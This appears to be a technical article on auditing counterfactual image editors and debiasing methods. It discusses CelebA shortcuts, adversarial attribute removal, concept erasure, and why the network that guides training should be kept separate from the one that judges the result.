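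Oueslati and colleagues regard C-VCE's inability to make this edit as a strength, because it keeps the images close to what occurs in CelebA. In an audit for decorrelation, the same result is a failure because the editor can't change the beard independently of gender. The success rate also doesn't show what the editor changed instead. C-VCE changed the pixels slightly more in this test (0.0182 on average) than in the paper's main comparison (0.0156), where it succeeded in 97.88% of cases. Some of the pixel change comes from compressing and rebuilding the image, but the editor may also have altered attributes that nobody measured.

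The most recent of these benchmarks relies less on an oracle for its main result. Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, published in October, trained a classifier for blond hair on CelebA photographs selected so that gender predicted the label in 98% of cases. In CelebA's own training split, the rule "women are blond and men are not" is right for only 55%. They then retrained the classifier with the help of edited images, and tested it on 1,000 real photographs balanced by hair colour and gender. The main score, Gain, is the share of errors that retraining removes:

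Gain = (accuracy after − accuracy before) / error rate before.

If accuracy rises from 70% to 85%, Gain is 50%. The final test uses real photographs with existing labels, so an oracle can't inflate the result by misclassifying edited faces, although an oracle does help choose the edits for retraining. The researchers give this result the most weight, followed by randomly chosen examples of the edits. Scores computed with other networks come last, because an edit with no recognisable meaning can do well on them if it affects several networks in the same way.

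Gain shows that a set of edits helped to correct a known shortcut, but it doesn't measure how many of the edits changed only hair colour. A method that exposes a correlation of 98% may also miss a weaker one. Jeanneret and colleagues made a similar objection to earlier tests that entangled two attributes completely, since real datasets contain many partial correlations at once.

A random sample of human labels can correct an audit of edits too, if people see each original beside its edited version. The sample must include approved edits, because the checkers approved the face-only edit in the first example. Suppose the checkers approve 900 of 1,000 edits, and people examine 150 of the 900 and find 30 in which the hair didn't change or the face did. Then about 20% of the approved edits are faulty, with a margin of error of 6 points, so about 720 of the 900 are correct. Labelling the 100 rejected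 edits as well would show how many of them were correct.

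## When the checker also guides training or filtering

A checker that only scores a model may misreport it but doesn't change it. Developers also use attribute classifiers to produce the model. The classifier can supply a loss or reward during training, act as an adversary that the model has to fool, filter the model's outputs, or determine when training stops. A classifier in any of these roles is called a guide here, and the network that produces the final figure is called the judge. If one network does both jobs, training favours whatever raises its score, even where the score is wrong. The developer in the earlier example used one network for both by adjusting a generator until the checker's figures for women and men were equal.

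### An adversary that seemed to have failed

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, demonstrated the problem with tweets. They trained a network to predict a tweet's sentiment and tried to keep the author's race out of its internal representation, the list of numbers it computes from each tweet. Their race labels were estimates based on location and wording. Let h(x) be the representation of tweet x, c the classifier that predicts the sentiment y from it, and adv an adversary that predicts race z from it. The adversary minimises its own loss, L(adv(h(x)), z), while the rest of the network minimises

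L(c(h(x)), y) − L(adv(h(x)), z).

Because of the minus sign, this second loss falls when the adversary does badly.

Half of the tweets came from each group, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. After 50 passes through the training data, the adversary's accuracy was 49.0%, as would be expected if the representation no longer contained information about race. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the representation and trained a new classifier on it, with the same architecture and the same tweets. It reached 56.0%, and 59.7% on tweets that had not been used in the adversarial training. Without an adversary the figure was 64.5%, so the method had removed some of the information but not all of it.

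Overfitting doesn't explain the difference, because new classifiers could also recover race from the training tweets. A more likely reason is that the network only has to defeat one adversary's current weights, which it can do by rearranging the information instead of deleting it, while the new classifier learns from a representation that has stopped changing. Stronger adversaries helped only a little. Using five at once lowered the new classifier's accuracy from 56.0% to 54.8%, and with ten the network could no longer learn the sentiment task. When race and sentiment were correlated in the training data, the new classifier reached 60.6%, and enlarging the adversary raised this to as much as 69.4%. Elazar and Goldberg concluded that the adversary's score "cannot be trusted" and that a separately trained classifier has to verify it.

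Researchers still use this test, and until recently most methods failed it. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) trained several kinds of classifier on representations cleaned by earlier methods and reported the highest accuracy. On representations fine-tuned for the main task, classifiers could still predict the attribute with accuracy 12 to 14 points above chance after the best earlier method, depending on the dataset. Two of the three datasets came from the tweet collection that Elazar and Goldberg had used for race. Obliviator, the method that Akbari and colleagues propose, reduced accuracy to about chance. It minimises a statistical measure of dependence, rather than training an adversary, and this measure is zero only if the representation and the attribute are independent.

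In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, published in October, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) use the same measure but keep more of the useful information than Obliviator does. On short biographies, classifiers trained after the erasure identified gender about 56% of the time, which is close to chance for that dataset, and profession about 74% of the time. With Obliviator, accuracy on profession was 56% to 61% at the same level of erasure. A method can therefore now pass the test on these datasets, at least against the classifiers researchers have tried.

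### How filtering amplifies a checker's mistakes

In an invented example, an image editor is meant to make dark-haired men blond. At first, 80% of its edits are correct, and the other 20% change only the face, making it more feminine and leaving the hair dark. A checker that has learned the shortcut approves 55% of the correct edits and 90% of the face-only ones. The developer repeatedly retrains the editor on the approved edits. After each round, the editor produces the two kinds in the same proportions as its new training data, so the ratio of face-only to correct edits is multiplied by 0.90/0.55, or 1.64. A separate judge without the shortcut approves 95% of the correct edits and 5% of the face-only ones.

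| Rounds of retraining | Correct edits | Approved by the checker | Approved by the separate judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 62% | 77% |
| 1 | 71% | 65% | 69% |
| 3 | 48% | 73% | 48% |
| 5 | 25% | 81% | 28% |

Before retraining, the checker's score for the editor was too low. After five rounds of retraining, the score had risen by 19 points, although the share of correct edits had fallen by 55 points.

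Filtering can work better than this in practice. Nam, Mo and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking the Spurious Causality of Conditional Generation via Fairness Intervention*, trained a generator on CelebA that takes "blond" or "not blond" as an instruction. Men make up 5.7% of the blond people in the training photographs, but by the researchers' estimate only 4.0% of the faces that an ordinary generator produced for "blond". To raise the share to 50%, they trained a gender classifier with 4,000 gender-labelled photographs. The classifier's labels determined how often the generator saw each group during its training. The researchers then used the classifier to discard generated images until half of the rest were men.

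The judge was a different network, trained with GroupDRO. The final set is 50% men by construction according to the filter's labels. The judge classified 47.1% of the set as men, but it also classified 47.15% of a reference set as men when the true share was half, so the shortfall seems to come from the judge's errors.

Without the rebalanced training, the filter did much worse, and the judge labelled only 38.5% of the images as men. A filter's rare false positives matter more when few of the candidates are men. Suppose that 4% are men, and that the filter labels 95% of the men correctly but also labels 1% of the women as men. Only 80% of the images it labels as men then show men, so a set balanced by its labels contains about 40% men. If 18% of the candidates are men, the judge's figure after rebalanced training alone, the set contains about 48%. These error rates are invented, but the results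 are close to both of the judge's figures for the filtered sets.

The guide and judge were separate networks here, but they probably shared training data, since the judge also appears to have trained on CelebA. The judge correctly classified 86.1% of blond men, or 155 of the 180 in CelebA's test split. At its test error rates, it would have labeled 44.5% of a half-male set as men, not 47.15%, perhaps because its training data included the reference photographs. If its error rates on generated faces match those on unfamiliar photographs, the correction formula from the earlier section turns 47.1% into 53%. Both estimates are close to the target.

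A larger gap in the evidence is that neither network checked whether the hair was blond, so a dark-haired man generated for the instruction "blond" would count towards the 50%. Nam and colleagues also compared the generated images as a set with real photographs of blond people. A large number of dark-haired men would affect the result of that comparison, but the result wouldn't show how many there were.

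### Detectors and teachers as guides

*DeCoDEx* (Fathi, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) edited chest X-rays to explain a classifier for effusion (fluid around the lungs). In one version of the training data, a black dot appeared on most images with effusion and few healthy ones. In another, real medical devices followed the same pattern. Ordinary edits often changed the classifier's answer by adding or removing the dot. *DeCoDEx* therefore guided the edits with a second network that detects the dot or the device, and penalized edits that changed this detector's output.

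One of the paper's scores is the share of edits that leave the detector's output unchanged. Steering raised it from 26% to 98% for dots and from 76% to 99% for devices. Since the same detector steered the edits and scored them, these figures mainly confirm that the steering worked as designed. The device detector also recognised only 79% of the devices in healthy patients' images. If it misses a device in the original, an edit can remove the device without changing the detector's output. A second score, for whether the dot or device survived the edit, also improved, but the paper doesn't specify which network computed it.

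The better evidence comes from real X-rays. Fathi and colleagues retrained the effusion classifier with the edited images added and measured its accuracy in the groups that go against the correlation:

| Group | Original training | With edited images |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy, dot | 8.0% | 53.1% |
| Effusion, no dot | 2.2% | 12.1% |
| Healthy, device | 84.9% | 85.9% |
| Effusion, no device | 75.2% | 76.3% |

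The detector's scores were nearly perfect for both datasets, but the edited images helped greatly with the dot shortcut and hardly at all with the device shortcut. Each device group had only 138 test images, so a one-point gain is one or two images. The device shortcut was also weaker, which left less to correct. The researchers did check one side effect with a separate network, which recognises the patient's sex and had no part in the steering. Its output changed by only 0.08 on average.

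*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer et al., October 2025) describes a method in which a teacher reviews edited training images. The method edits each image until the classifier under repair, called the student, changes its answer. If the teacher finds that the real feature hasn't changed, the edited image joins the training data with its original label. For example, an edit might make a blond woman look like a man, so that the student no longer labels the person blond. If the teacher finds that the hair is still blond, the image becomes a training example of a blond man.

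The main teacher was an oracle network trained on data without the planted correlation. On simple pictures of squares, the researchers also tried a human teacher, a program that checked whether the edit had changed the right region, and a teacher that decided at random. The oracle, the human and the program all improved the student, the oracle most of all, while the random teacher reduced it to guessing. The benefit therefore came from the accuracy of the teacher's feedback, not from the extra images. A teacher with the same shortcut as the student would also classify the new blond man as not blond, so the student's error would go uncorrected.

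The same teacher also decides which version of the student to keep, choosing the one whose edits it accepts most often. Ordinary validation accuracy is unreliable here because validation sets contain too few images from the rare groups, as Delzer and Bender found. If the teacher shared the student's shortcut, it would accept most edits from the start, and this rule could select the uncorrected student.

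The researchers measured success by the average accuracy over the four groups, not by the teacher's approval. That average rose from 51.3% to 79.6% for smiling, where the planted shortcut was a copyright tag, and from 72.7% to 79.1% for blond hair. The blond-hair student had less room to improve, but its oracle may also have been worse. Removing the planted tags leaves data without that shortcut, whereas CelebA links blond hair to women even before anyone strengthens the correlation. If the blond-hair oracle was trained on CelebA as published, it may have learned a milder form of the same bias.

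### A reward and two outside judges

In *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation* (July 2026), Onoda, Parmas and colleagues trained an image generator on one demographic scorer and evaluated it with that scorer and two others. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to vary the perceived race of the people it draws. CLIP supplied the reward by scoring each image for five racial categories. The training compared images in small sets and credited an image for a category only if it was the best example of that category in its set, so different images could earn credit for different categories.

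The researchers then generated 16 images for each of 200 occupations and labelled them with CLIP, FairFace and the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL. If p_d is the share of images in category d, their fairness score is

F = 1 − Σ|p_d − 1/5| / 1.6,

which is 1 if the five categories are equally common and 0 if only one appears.

| Labels from | Part in training | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
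| CLIP | Reward | 0.423 | 0.659 | 0.236 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | None | 0.286 | 0.644 | 0.358 |
| FairFace | None | 0.494 | 0.771 | 0.277 |

The gain was no smaller under the separate judges. The scores moved in different directions only when the researchers enlarged the image sets. Going from 5 images to 13 raised the CLIP-based score, which was the reward, from 0.664 to 0.703, while the Qwen2.5-VL score fell from 0.642 to 0.629 and the FairFace score from 0.773 to 0.759. These are single training runs, and repeated runs at one setting varied by about as much as these two drops, so the judges' scores may only have levelled off. A developer who looked only at the reward would still have chosen 13 images and reported further progress.

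Changing the prompts made more difference than changing the judge. The gain measured by FairFace fell from 0.28 to about 0.11 with each of three other wordings for the same occupations.

The guide and judges were also not fully separate. Onoda and colleagues used labelled photographs from the FairFace dataset to choose the phrases that define CLIP's categories, so the reward was partly fitted to the labels of one judge's dataset. Where FairFace's label was Indian or Latino, all three networks agreed on only 14% to 26% of the images. On the images where all three agreed, the score still rose from 0.284 to 0.695. This is good evidence of an improvement, but its exact size is uncertain because the researchers left human evaluation for later work.

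### Keeping the guide and the judge apart

These cases support the rule that the network used for the final measurement should not also be used to produce the model, including to choose training settings or select among saved versions. If a developer scores twenty versions with that network and keeps the one with the highest score, the network has been used as a filter. An auditor should ask which networks influenced these choices and reserve one source of labels for evaluating the version the developer has already chosen.

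Evaluating with a separate classifier only exposes errors that it doesn't share with the classifier that guides training or filtering. Elazar and Goldberg's new classifier learned from the same tweets as the adversary but could still reveal the leak, because the problem lay in the adversary's training and the data contained equal numbers from both groups. When the data are skewed, any network trained on them can learn the same shortcut, so a second network trained on those data is not an independent check.

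Suppose the judge in the editing example is another CelebA-trained network, which approves 60% of the correct edits and 85% of the face-only ones. Over the five rounds, the share of correct edits falls from 80% to 25%, but the judge's approval rate rises from 65% to 79% and seems to confirm the first checker's figure. The judge should therefore come from the label sources that share least with CelebA in the earlier ranking. In this example, a person comparing a hundred edits from the first round with a hundred from the last would see the decline.
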